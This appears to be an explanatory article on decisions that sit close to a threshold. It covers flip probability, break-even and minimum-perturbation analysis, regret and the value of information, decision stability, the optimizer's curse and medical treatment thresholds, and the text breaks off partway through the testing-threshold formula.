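# Knife-edge decisions and how to oversee them

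## What makes a decision a knife-edge, and how to measure it

A knife-edge decision is one whose right answer changes if an input moves by less than the error in estimating it. A doctor faces such a decision when a patient's risk is close to the level at which treatment starts to do more good than harm. An election official faces one when a few dozen votes separate two candidates. Both compare an estimate with a critical value, and an ordinary error could have put the estimate on the other side. Decision analysts have studied the problem since at least the 1960s, mostly under the names sensitivity analysis and threshold analysis.

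The simplest case is a choice between two options. Suppose an analyst estimates that option A is 1 unit better than option B, where a unit might be a month of life or a million dollars, and that the error in this estimate has a standard deviation of 2 units, so about two thirds of such estimates land within 2 units of the truth. The analyst should choose A, since it is more likely to be better. But B could easily be better, and the chance of that can be calculated from the estimated difference and the standard deviation of the error.

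### Margin, error and flip probability

The *threshold* is the value of an estimate at which the best choice changes. Here it is a difference of zero, where A and B are equally good. The *margin* is the distance between the estimate and the threshold, here 1 unit. A *flip* occurs when correcting the estimate changes the best choice. The *flip probability* is the chance, given what the decision-maker knows, that the true value lies on the other side of the threshold from the estimate.

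Write m for the margin and s for the standard deviation of the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the analyst knew nothing about the difference beforehand, then the true difference also follows a bell curve, with its centre at m and a standard deviation of s. A flip requires a true difference below zero, and zero lies m/s standard deviations below the centre. Therefore

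flip probability = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a lead of 1 and an error of 2, this is Φ(−0.5), or 31 percent. With a lead of 6 and the same error it is Φ(−3), or 0.13 percent.

| Margin divided by error | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

The formula uses the error in the *difference* between the options. If an analyst scores A and B separately, with independent errors of 1.4 units each, the error in the difference is about 2 units, the square root of the sum of their squares. An error that raises both scores equally does not affect the difference. If the threshold is also uncertain, with an error of standard deviation t, then s in the formula becomes √(s² + t²).

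These flip probabilities depend heavily on the assumptions that the analyst's method is unbiased and that there is no strong prior knowledge about the options. If the method overstates A by 1 unit, a 1-unit lead shrinks to zero and the flip probability is 50 percent. If it overstates A by 4 units, even the 6-unit lead has a flip probability of 16 percent. Prior knowledge can raise or lower the flip probability. If experience with similar choices shows that the options usually differ by about 1 unit in either direction, an estimated lead of 1 is partly luck, and the flip probability rises from 31 to 41 percent. If earlier studies instead put A ahead by 3 units with an error of 1, the combined estimate is a lead of 2.6 with an error of 0.9, and the flip probability falls to about 0.2 percent.

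The margin by which a probability passes a decision threshold doesn't show how likely further evidence is to change the decision, yet many practical rules use only the margin. For instance, operators of an intrusion alarm treat a probability far above the alarm threshold as settled. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) defines the same-decision probability as the chance that a decision would stay the same after further specified observations. In its example, a computer network has four sensors and raises an alarm when the probability of an intrusion passes 55 percent. The probability is 60 percent when the two weakest sensors report an intrusion and 74 percent when the two strongest do, so both cases raise the alarm. The chance that this decision would survive readings from the other two sensors is only 53 percent in the first case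 and 100 percent in the second.

That pair still agrees with the margins, so Chen and colleagues built another in which the decision with the larger margin is less likely to survive further evidence. With the threshold at 50 percent, a decision based on a belief of 77.5 percent had a 78 percent chance of surviving, while one based on a belief of 59.9 percent was certain to survive because the unread sensors were too weak to pull the belief below 50 percent. Even a decision with a same-decision probability of 100 percent can be wrong, since at a belief of 59.9 percent there is still a 40 percent chance that nobody has broken in. The same-decision probability covers the evidence that could still be collected, whereas the flip probability in the formula above covers the truth. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, extended the analysis to changes in the threshold itself.

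### Three sources of instability

A decision can be unstable because the margin between options is small. In *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017) found that shifting one study's odds ratio for death by about 1 percent changed which of six clot-dissolving treatments came out best.

A decision can also be unstable because the consequences jump at a threshold. Alabama's definition of intellectual disability, at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), includes an IQ of 70 or below, so a few points of measurement error can decide whether the state may execute a prisoner. Without such a jump, a small margin means the options are nearly equal in value and a flip does little harm, but with one, a mistake does the same harm however close the case is.

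The remaining source of knife-edges is a structure that magnifies errors in the inputs. If an epidemic doubles every 3 days, cases grow about 1,000-fold in 30 days, but if the true doubling time is 3.5 days, they grow only 380-fold. For small errors, the output error is roughly the input error times the slope (the change in output per unit of input). A steep slope can turn a comfortable margin into a thin one, and so can a long chain of uncertain claims.

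Knowing the source helps in choosing a remedy. When the margin is small, more data will usually help. When the slope is steep, the effort should go to the one input that the slope multiplies. When the consequences jump, changing the rule so that they rise gradually may be easier than measuring each case more precisely.

### Finding the break-even values

Most decisions depend on more than one estimate, so measuring how close a decision is to flipping begins with listing its inputs. In *Primer on Medical Decision Analysis*, Krahn, Naglie and colleagues (1997) set out a procedure and applied it to giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that doctors treat with the steroid prednisone. The doctor can treat every patient with suspicious symptoms, treat nobody, or biopsy an artery at the temple and treat only the patients who test positive. The inputs include the share of these patients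 who have the disease, which they put at 50 percent, the accuracy of the biopsy, the chance of complications from prednisone, and a utility for each outcome. The utility is a number from 0 to 1 that represents quality of life. With the best estimate for every input, the biopsy strategy scores 0.9435, treating everybody 0.9215 and treating nobody 0.9046.

The analyst then varies one input at a time, holding the others at their best estimates, until two strategies have the same score. The input's value at that point is its threshold, or *break-even value*. If it lies within the range that the evidence makes plausible, the decision is sensitive to that input. Krahn and colleagues recommended a table with a row for each input, giving its best estimate, its plausible range, its break-even value and whether the decision is sensitive to it. With more than two strategies, an input may have more than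 one break-even value, and the table should list them all.

The comparison with the realistic range is the step that people most often skip. It is tempting to rank inputs by how far they move the result. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (*Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013)) 

shows why that ranking can mislead. In a network of linked probabilities, some inputs shift the probability of an outcome a great deal without changing which outcome is most likely, while others barely shift it and do change the answer. The paper therefore gives each input an "admissible deviation", a pair of numbers for how far the input can fall and how far it can rise before a different outcome takes the lead.

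Krahn and colleagues also used the same sweeps to find mistakes in the model, varying each probability from 0 to 1. In one faulty version of the arteritis model, the score for treating everybody fell as biopsies became more unpleasant, although nobody has a biopsy under that strategy. The cause was a variable name with one letter wrongly capitalised. An unexpected flip can come from a typing error like this, so it is worth ruling that out before treating the flip as a real finding.

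The next step is to vary inputs together. When Krahn and colleagues varied two utilities at once, the unpleasantness of the biopsy and the quality of life with the disease, treating everybody was better than the biopsy strategy only if both utilities were near the extremes of their plausible ranges. They then varied the prevalence of the disease as well. No plausible pair of utilities favoured treating everybody at a prevalence of 25 percent, but nearly every pair did at 75 percent. Finally, they set all the inputs to favour each strategy in turn, and under these extreme assumptions each of the three strategies could be the best choice.

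An extreme scenario shows that a flip is possible, but not how likely it is. Krahn and colleagues pointed out that estimating the likelihood requires a probability distribution for each input, which analysts often lack. Where distributions are available, a computer can draw a random value for each input, recompute the scores, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which another option wins estimates the flip probability.

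Krahn and colleagues distinguished two situations that can have the same flip probability. In a "toss-up", the options have nearly the same value, which is useful to know. In the other, one option may be much better, but the evidence is too poor to identify it. A lead of 1 unit with an error of 2 and a lead of 100 units with an error of 200 both have a flip probability of 31 percent, but the loss from a mistake can be a hundred times as large in the second case.

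### The smallest change that makes another option best

A break-even value applies to a single input. Another approach considers all the probabilities together and finds the smallest change to them that would make a different option best. Isaacs (1963), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, studied how a decision depends on subjective probabilities. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, outlined six ways to help a decision-maker who is not satisfied with the available probabilities. They examined one closely, the minimum-perturbation problem, and gave an iterative algorithm for solving it.

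Suppose an organiser must choose between a field with tents, an indoor hall and a larger field without tents for a summer event. The forecast gives a 50 percent chance of dry weather, 30 percent of light rain and 20 percent of heavy rain. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows:

| Site | Dry (50%) | Light rain (30%) | Heavy rain (20%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with tents | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6.2 |
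| Indoor hall | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Large open field | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The field with tents leads both alternatives by 0.2. The smallest shift in probability that would tie it with the hall is from the state where the tents have their greatest advantage over the hall to the state where they have their greatest disadvantage. The tents' payoff is 4 higher than the hall's in dry weather and 6 lower in heavy rain. Each percentage point moved from dry weather to heavy rain therefore reduces the lead by 0.1, and moving 2 points eliminates it. The probabilities are then 48, 30 and 22 percent, and both sites have an expected payoff of 6.0.

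For the large open field, the smallest shift that produces a tie moves probability from light rain to dry weather. Each point closes the gap by 0.06, so a tie takes 3.3 points. The hall needs only 2 points, which is therefore the minimum perturbation for the whole decision, and any further shift in that direction makes the hall the best site. The hall and the field had the same expected payoff under the original forecast, but a much smaller error in the organiser's probabilities would bring the hall level with the best site. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest 5 points could not distinguish the original forecast from the one that produces this tie.

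Which change is smallest depends on how we measure it. The calculation above counts the probability that moves from one state to another. Ordinary straight-line distance gives almost the same answer: the nearest tie takes 2.1 points from dry weather and adds 0.3 to light rain and 1.8 to heavy rain. A simple break-even test is less cautious. If the chance of heavy rain rises and the other two shrink in proportion to keep the total at 100 percent, the tie comes only after a rise of 2.6 points.

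A tie may be too strict a standard, because just past the tie the organiser loses almost nothing by keeping the tents. *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* modifies the method to find the nearest distribution under which switching would save some fixed amount. If the organiser cares only about losses of 0.5 or more, the hall has to move from 0.2 behind the tents to 0.5 ahead, which takes a shift of 7 points.

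Phillippo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to medical evidence. A network meta-analysis lets researchers rank a set of treatments by combining trials that each compare only some of them. For each trial result, they divided the gap between the leading treatment and a rival by the result's influence on that gap. This gives the change in the result that would make the two treatments tie. The smallest such changes upwards and downwards set the limits of an interval within which the recommendation stays the same. According to *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations*, the recommendation is robust to imprecision in a result if that result's confidence interval lies wholly inside this interval.

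The method can also show that a decision is robust. In a network of 41 treatments for social anxiety, with 100 studies, Phillippo and colleagues found that no comparison had a confidence range wide enough to change the recommendation. Only five of the 84 comparisons would have changed it if shifted by up to 0.8 standard deviations, 0.8 being an amount that behavioural scientists regard as large. Reviewers could check those five in detail instead of all 84. For the clot-dissolving drugs, by contrast, the thresholds were so small that Phillippo and colleagues thought a likely decision would be to recommend any of three treatments, leaving aside cost and side effects.

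### Joint errors

Testing inputs one at a time can make a fragile decision look safe. Suppose a decision depends on ten inputs, and each would have to be wrong by two standard deviations to flip the decision by itself. Each input passes when tested alone. But if the effects add up and the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, times that of a single input. The margin is then only 0.63 of the combined standard deviation, and the flip probability is 26 percent. If all ten inputs were wrong in the unfavourable direction, an error of one fifth of a standard deviation in each would be enough to flip the decision.

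Phillippo and colleagues gave a formula for the nearest joint change that covers such cases. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the amounts by which each input must move alone, the nearest joint flip lies at a distance of

1 / √(1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …).

Two inputs with separate thresholds of 3 and 4 have a joint threshold of 2.4, which is closer than either. If each input is measured in units of its standard deviation, and the errors are normal and independent, the joint threshold equals the margin divided by the error and can be used directly in the flip-probability formula. So where effects simply add, the one-at-a-time results are all that somebody needs to calculate the joint threshold.

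When inputs interact, testing them separately and combining the results afterwards is not enough. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains the problem with a cube whose sides represent the ranges of three inputs. Varying one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. All the points reached lie within a ball that just fits inside the cube. With three inputs the ball fills about half the cube, but with ten it contains only a quarter of one percent of the possible combinations. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) reports that most modelling work includes no sensitivity analysis, and that most published analyses still vary inputs one at a time, though this varies by discipline.

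Joint errors can also change which option replaces the current best one. One trial in the clot-dissolving network compared three treatments and so supplied two results. Changing either result alone by about 0.12 on the logarithmic scale made treatment 4 the best. Treatment 5 seemed unlikely to come first, since that required changing one of the results by 5.28. But when Phillippo and colleagues changed both results together, shifts of 0.14 and 0.02 were enough to put treatment 5 first. A fault in the trial, such as failing to conceal from patients which drug they received, could plausibly shift both results.

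### Narrow error bars and shared bias

The flip probability is only as accurate as the error estimate used to calculate it, and published error bars usually cover only random variation. They leave out error from poor randomisation, patients dropping out, and differences between the people in a trial and the people the decision will affect. Phillippo and colleagues warned that bias may move a study's result beyond the 95 percent confidence interval, so they checked which studies could flip the recommendation under a plausible bias, even where random error could not.

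Underestimating the error does the most harm when a decision looks safe. Suppose the analyst believes the standard deviation is 2, but it is actually 4. For a 1-unit lead, the flip probability is then 40 percent instead of 31, and the analyst already knew that choice was close. For the 6-unit lead, it is 6.7 percent instead of 0.13, about fifty times as high. A reviewer should therefore ask where the error figure came from before accepting that a wide margin makes a decision safe.

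Repeating a measurement reduces only the errors that differ from one repetition to the next. Suppose 100 measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 units, and all share an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Averaging reduces the independent error to 0.2. An analyst who ignores the shared bias will put the flip probability for a 1-unit lead at less than one in a million, but including the bias raises the error to √(0.2² + 1²), or 1.02, and the flip probability to 16 percent. A thousand more measurements would hardly change that probability. Similarly, in the clot-dissolving trials, the separate studies comparing treatments 1 and 2 had little influence on the recommendation, but a modest bias common to all of them could have reversed it.

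Joseph Clifton Smith, the prisoner in *Hamm v. Smith*, had five IQ scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. If each has a standard error of 3 points, the score of 72 alone gives a 25 percent chance that his true score is 70 or below. The average of the five is 74.6. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 1.3 points and the chance falls to 0.03 percent. Adding a shared error of 3 points would raise it to 8 percent. These figures ignore prior knowledge, and the experts disagreed about how to use it.

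The justices of the US Supreme Court divided over much the same issue. Justice Alito, in dissent, argued that courts can combine scores into a more precise estimate, and that higher scores deserve more weight because anxiety, fatigue or lack of effort tend to lower a result. Justice Sotomayor, concurring in the decision to dismiss the case, cited an earlier ruling that a flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, can repeatedly produce similar scores. She also cited a professional association's view that when all the scores lie close to the boundary, the true score may be lower than any of them. The Court dismissed the case in May 2026 without choosing a method, which left in place a trial judge's finding that Smith is intellectually disabled. The judge had called it a "close case" on the scores and settled it with other kinds of evidence, including school records and testimony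 about how Smith managed in daily life.

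## What a wrong choice costs when the options are close

The flip probability is the chance that a choice is wrong, but it doesn't measure how much worse the wrong choice is. The usual measure of that is *regret*, the difference in true value between the best option and the chosen one. When two options are close in value, picking the wrong one causes little regret, and the regret can never exceed the error in the estimate. In several common situations, however, that limit is not very reassuring.

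### Regret and the size of the error

Suppose an analyst's estimate puts option A ahead of option B by a margin of m units, but B is really better by r units. The estimated difference is then wrong by m + r. Choosing A produces a regret of r, so after any wrong choice

regret = error − margin.

Since the margin is never negative, the regret is at most the error. For the same reason, an error can reverse a choice only if it exceeds the true difference between the options. If A appears to lead by 1 unit but the estimate overstates A's lead by 4 units, then B is really 3 units better, and the regret from choosing A is 3.

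If the analyst scores each option separately and every score is within e units of the truth, the limit on the loss becomes 2e. This holds for any number of options, because at worst the chosen option's score is too high by e and the best option's score is too low by e.

This argument applies to errors in value. An error in an input, such as a temperature or a probability, must first be multiplied by the rate at which the value changes with that input. If each degree changes the difference in value between two options by at most 5 units, a thermometer that is wrong by 0.1 degrees can cause a regret of at most 0.5 units.

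### Flat maxima

Many decisions consist of picking a point on a scale, such as a dose, a price or the probability at which to act. Expected payoffs usually change very little near the best point, a pattern that decision analysts call a *flat maximum*. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards reported in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) that analysts had already rediscovered it about a dozen times.

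In one example, a person looks at two objects and says which is brighter, earning 1 cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. After each look, the person assigns a probability to the first object being brighter, and every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The best policy is to name the first object whenever that probability exceeds 50 percent, which earns 0.75 cents per trial on average. Someone who names the first object only above 75 percent earns 0.69 cents, only 8 percent less. Even a person who picks a new cutoff at random for each trial loses only about 11 percent.

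A small error in the cutoff loses little money because it changes few answers, and each changed answer loses little. If the cutoff is off by a distance d, where d is a fraction such as 0.25, the person answers differently in a fraction d of the trials. In those trials the two answers have similar expected payoffs, so each changed answer costs d cents on average. The average loss is therefore d² cents per trial. A cutoff that is off by 5 percentage points costs 0.0025 cents per trial, or a third of one percent of the earnings.

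These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, since a person who ignores the objects and tosses a coin still earns half a cent. Careful looking can add at most another quarter of a cent, and using the 75 percent cutoff loses a quarter of that gain. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also pointed out that a small percentage of a huge stake is still a lot of money. For example, 1 percent of a billion dollars is 10 million dollars. The result also depends on having a continuous scale, or at least many closely spaced choices. If there are only a few widely spaced choices, none of them may be near the best point.

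A flat maximum also makes it hard to learn from experience. Since quite different policies produce similar results, people can easily credit their judgement for differences that are due to luck.

### The value of knowing more

The *expected value of perfect information* is the average gain from learning the true values before choosing. It equals the expected regret of the choice that looks best now, because perfect information would remove that regret. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as an upper limit on the expected gain from research, and stresses that information has value only if it changes the decision.

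For a choice between two options with a lead of m and a normal error of standard deviation s,

value of perfect information = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s),

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(−m/s) is the flip probability. The formula makes the same assumptions as the flip probability. It rests on an integral that Raiffa and Schlaifer first discussed in the 1960s, according to Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*.

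With a lead of 1 and an error of 2, φ(0.5) is 0.352 and the flip probability is 0.309, so perfect information is worth 2 × 0.352 − 1 × 0.309, or about 0.40 units. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Lead | Error | Flip probability | Average regret if the choice is wrong | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 31% | 0.013 | 0.004 |
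| 6 | 2 | 0.13% | 0.6 | 0.0008 |

The decisions with leads of 1 and 0.01 have the same flip probability, but the expected loss is 100 times larger for the first. The second is a toss-up, or well-measured tie, and a coin flip can settle it. With a lead of 0 and an error of 2, the options also look equal, but one may well be 2 or 3 units better. A coin flip is still as good as any other method if this decision can't wait, but if it can, more information is worth the most in this case.

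For a given error, perfect information is worth the most when the lead is zero, at 0.4 times the error. A decision-maker can use this as a quick upper limit on the total cost of further study, including review and delay. If the error is 0.02 units, no investigation can be worth more than 0.008 units.

In an example from the guide, a government should adopt a health policy if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes. Suppose the estimate is 520 with a standard deviation of 100. The government should adopt the policy, yet perfect information would be worth about 31 prevented strokes. With the same estimate but a standard deviation of 5, further research would be almost worthless.

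Both calculations differ from a test of statistical significance. With a lead of 1 and an error of 2, A is still the better bet, even though the difference is not statistically significant. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* argues that the choice between treatments should depend only on their average net benefits, whether or not the difference is significant. The uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to collect more data. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses perfect information to make that decision. If continuing a trial would not be worthwhile even if the next stage revealed the whole truth, the researchers can stop, because real data are worth less.

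Understating the error distorts the value of information even more than it distorts the flip probability. With a lead of 6 and an error of 2, perfect information is worth 0.0008 units. If the error is really 4, it is worth 0.12 units, about 150 times as much.

### Payoffs that jump and verdicts that are true or false

A traveller who reaches the platform a minute late may lose an hour waiting for the next train. The regret is then 60 times the error in the estimated walking time. This is consistent with the limit on regret, because the traveller's error in value was also an hour. But a small error in an input no longer guarantees a small error in value, so having an accurate watch doesn't mean the traveller would lose little time by making a mistake.

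Verdicts that must be true or false have the same structure. Suppose a football referee believes with 51 percent probability that the ball crossed the line, and that a right call is worth 1 unit and a wrong one nothing. Awarding the goal has an expected value of 0.51, and tossing a coin has an expected value of 0.50, only 0.01 less. A video replay that settled the question would raise the expected value to 1, a gain of 0.49 over awarding the goal without it.

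The flat-maximum result therefore applies to the referee's choice given the present evidence, not to the harm from a wrong call. In an uncertain verdict of this kind, one call is always better than the other by a full unit, but the referee doesn't know which. The case for further checking is strongest when the probability is near the threshold.

### Stable decision problems

Whether small errors have small costs depends on the loss function, which gives the cost of each decision for each possible state of the world. It also depends on the decision-maker's opinion, meaning the probabilities assigned to those states. Kadane and Chuang (1978), in *Stable Decision Problems*, gave a precise definition. An analyst writes down approximate versions of the loss function and the opinion, and picks a decision whose expected loss is within a small amount ε of the lowest possible under those approximations.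 We then judge the decision by the true loss function and the true probabilities. The problem is *strongly stable* if

lim (ε → 0) lim sup (n → ∞) [true expected loss of the chosen decision − lowest possible true expected loss] = 0

for every sequence, numbered by n, in which the approximation and the truth converge on the same loss function and opinion. In other words, the expected regret must vanish as the approximations improve, whatever form the errors take. If it vanishes only for certain nearly optimal decisions, the problem is *weakly stable*.

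Kadane and Chuang proved that a problem is strongly stable under any opinion if the loss is bounded and changes continuously with the unknown quantity, at a rate that does not depend on the decision. A problem can also be stable when the loss jumps. In one of their examples, someone must say whether a quantity is above or below a limit and pays a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. The problem is stable if the probability is spread smoothly around the limit, because a slight shift then moves only a little probability across it.

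The decision can become unstable if a lump of probability lies exactly on the limit. Suppose the probabilities are 40 percent below the limit, 30 percent at the limit and 30 percent above it, and a wrong answer loses 1 unit. If the analyst's approximation places the lump slightly below the limit, "below" appears to have a 70 percent chance of being right. If the lump is really slightly above, "below" has only a 40 percent chance and "above" has 60. Choosing "below" then gives an expected regret of 0.2 units, however small the misplacement is. A factory that makes a product to match a legal limit exactly could create such a lump.

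Squared error, which measures loss as the square of an estimate's distance from the truth, causes a different problem. The best estimate under this loss is the mean. Kadane and Chuang showed that squared error is unstable with any opinion of finite variance if the unknown quantity can be any real number. Suppose an analyst is certain that a quantity is 0, when there is one chance in 1,000 that it is 1,000. The true mean is 1, and estimating 0 adds 1 to the expected loss. If there is instead one chance in a million that the quantity is a million, the analyst's probabilities are much more accurate, but the added loss is still 1. The added loss can grow without limit if the extreme value rises faster than its probability falls.

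If the quantity has known upper and lower limits, squared error is stable again. Absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the true value, is also stable for any opinion under which the average distance is finite. The best estimate under absolute error is the median, which hardly moves when there is a tiny chance of an extreme value. In practice, an analyst who faces an uncapped loss therefore has to examine very unlikely outcomes, even if the estimate of the typical outcome is excellent.

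Evidence can have the same effect as a cap. *Bayesian Robustness and Stability* (Kadane and Srinivasan, 1996) considers problems in which the data make extreme values so implausible that the loss multiplied by the likelihood stays bounded. It reports Salinetti's result that, under mild continuity assumptions, such a problem is stable against errors in the prior probabilities if and only if some nearly optimal decisions stay within a fixed range as the approximations converge.

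Stability is a yes-or-no property. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) instead measures how fast the expected cost of a decision can rise when its assumptions are slightly wrong. *Posterior sensitivity* concerns errors in the probabilities of a model's unknown parameters after learning from data. It is small if the expected cost is nearly the same for all plausible parameter values, even when the parameters are very uncertain, and it disappears once they are known. *Likelihood sensitivity* concerns errors in the model that links the parameters to outcomes, and learning the parameters does not remove it.

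Their example is a seller who sets a price without knowing how strongly it affects demand. On the best estimates, average demand is 5 units minus half a unit per dollar of price, so a price of $5 maximises expected revenue at $12.50. By their formulas, lowering the price to $4 reduces expected revenue by 4 percent, posterior sensitivity by 36 percent and likelihood sensitivity by 20 percent. Because expected revenue changes little near its maximum, the seller can gain a good deal of robustness for a small loss. However, these figures are for the revenue from a single price. To find out whether a decision might flip, an analyst would need to apply the same measure to the difference between the options.

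The remaining sensitivity to the model can be harmless or serious, depending on the question. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2014) give the example of a statistician who fits a bell curve to data from an exponential distribution. With plenty of data, the estimated mean will be about right, but the fitted curve will put 16 percent of the values below zero, and an exponential distribution has no negative values. This mistake would not affect a decision that depends only on the average, but it could change one that depends on the chance of a particular range of values.

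### One error repeated over many cases

The loss from a wrong choice can be negligible in one case but large when the same choice affects many people. Suppose a national guideline recommends treatment A over treatment B for a million patients, based on an estimated lead of 0.01 months of life per patient with an error of 0.02. Perfect information is then worth 0.004 months per patient, or about three hours, which adds up to about 4,000 months, or 330 years of life, across all the patients.

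The expected total would be the same if a million doctors each made an independent error of that size. But correcting those errors would require investigating each case, whereas a single study could correct the guideline. The study's benefit grows with the number of patients, but most of its cost does not. A shared error also concentrates the risk. The guideline has a 69 percent chance of being right, in which case nothing is lost, and a 31 percent chance of being wrong, with an average loss of about 1,100 years of life.

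Tossing a coin can also help later patients. If doctors assign the treatments at random and record the results, they are running a trial that compares them. Giving everybody the treatment with the slight lead would not provide that comparison.

### An opponent who chooses the error

Random errors rarely reverse a large difference between options, and reversing a small one loses little. With an error of standard deviation 2, the expected regret is at most 0.34 units, whatever the true difference is. An opponent can do much more harm. A supplier that knows its product is 1.9 units worse than a rival's and can inflate the buyer's estimate by 2 units can cause a regret of 1.9 every time. The regret is still smaller than the error, but the opponent can push it close to that limit and can also look for cases where the payoffs jump.

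The most cautious response is statistician Abraham Wald's *minimax* rule, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Watson and Holmes compared it to playing against a malevolent Nature that sees the decision before choosing the outcome. They objected that the rule is extremely pessimistic because it ignores evidence about which outcomes are plausible. They preferred methods that consider the worst case only among probability distributions within a fixed distance of the analyst's own.

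Even a short distance can matter. Under the distance measure in Gotoh and colleagues' pricing example, the worst case at a small distance δ raises the expected cost by about √(2δ) standard deviations of the cost, so making δ a hundred times smaller reduces the added cost only tenfold. A worst-case analysis may be too cautious for ordinary random error. When there is a real opponent, the relevant distance is how much that opponent could change, and a decision is safe from manipulation if its margin exceeds the largest shift the opponent could produce.

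### The best-looking of many options

People who pick the highest-scoring of many options should expect it to turn out worse than its score. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every score is unbiased, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out their examples and a short proof. The chosen option has at least as high a score as the truly best option, and at most as high a true value. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Because the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages at least zero.

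Suppose ten options have the same true value, and each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be too high by 1.54 units on average. With three options the figure is 0.85, and with two it is 0.56. The effect shrinks as the true values move apart, because the highest score then more often belongs to the best option. The following figures for three evenly spaced options come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, after an error in their simulation had led them to understate the disappointment:

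| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Someone who picks one of ten equal options may be disappointed but has no regret, since no other choice would have been better. Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the procedure leads people to overestimate the value of the option they choose, but does not lead to bad choices among the options.

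That inflated value can still cause a mistake in the next decision. If all ten options are exactly as good as the status quo, the best-looking one will seem about 1.5 units better. A manager who gives up 1 unit to switch to it gets nothing in return. Its apparent lead over the runner-up averages 0.54 units, even though the true difference is zero. Gelman and two colleagues studied decision trees with several stages, where an analyst who picks the best-looking branch at each stage will overstate the value of the whole tree. Errors that all options share reduce the effect, since raising every score equally does not help any option win.

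Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate, giving less weight to scores with larger errors. If all the errors are equal and the prior is the same for every option, this lowers the winner's score without changing which option wins. If the errors differ, the winner can change. Suppose that similar options have averaged 5 units with a standard deviation of 2. Option A scores 10 with an error of 4, and option B scores 8 with an error of 1. The combined estimates are 6.0 for A and 7.4 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

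Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no sound basis for the prior. He proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option that would still reach it under the largest error, measured in units of that option's own error. If the minimum is 6, option A can tolerate an error of one unit and option B can tolerate two, so B is again the better choice. If the minimum is 7.5, A can tolerate 0.63 units and B can tolerate 0.5, so A is better. This method needs no prior, but the choice depends on the minimum the decision-maker sets. In this example, it switches from B to A when the minimum rises above 7⅓.

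## Medicine: treating patients near a risk threshold

A doctor often has to choose a treatment before knowing whether the patient has the disease. The choice depends on whether the probability of disease is above or below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the treatment helps people who have the disease and harms people who don't.

### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the average benefit of treating someone who has it and C the average harm of treating someone who doesn't, both in the same units. Compared with no treatment, treating produces an average gain of pB − (1 − p)C. The gain is zero when p equals

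treatment threshold = C / (C + B).

The doctor should treat if the chance of disease is above this value and not if it is below. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, credits the formula to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. Safe and effective treatments have much lower thresholds, and the primer suggests that the threshold for giving antibiotics for pneumonia may be under 10 percent. Many physicians would give blood thinners at a 5 to 10 percent chance of a clot in the lung if an allergy rules out the definitive scan. A threshold in that range implies they regard missing a clot as 9 to 19 times as bad as treating a patient who has none.

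Doctors can seldom put B and C on one scale, because the harms include side effects, money and drug resistance. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, therefore start from the probability p and calculate that B/C must be at least (1 − p)/p to justify treatment. In their example, a healthy 35-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6 percent chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat an infection that will cause symptoms is at least about 16 times as bad as treating one that won't. The doctor and patient can discuss whether that is plausible without giving every harm a number.

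### Testing before treating

A doctor can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this choice. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result.

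Let S be the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive. Let F be its false-positive rate, the share of people without the disease who test positive, and T the harm or cost of the test itself. Setting the average results of neighbouring policies equal gives

testing threshold = (F·C + T) / (F·C + S·B)

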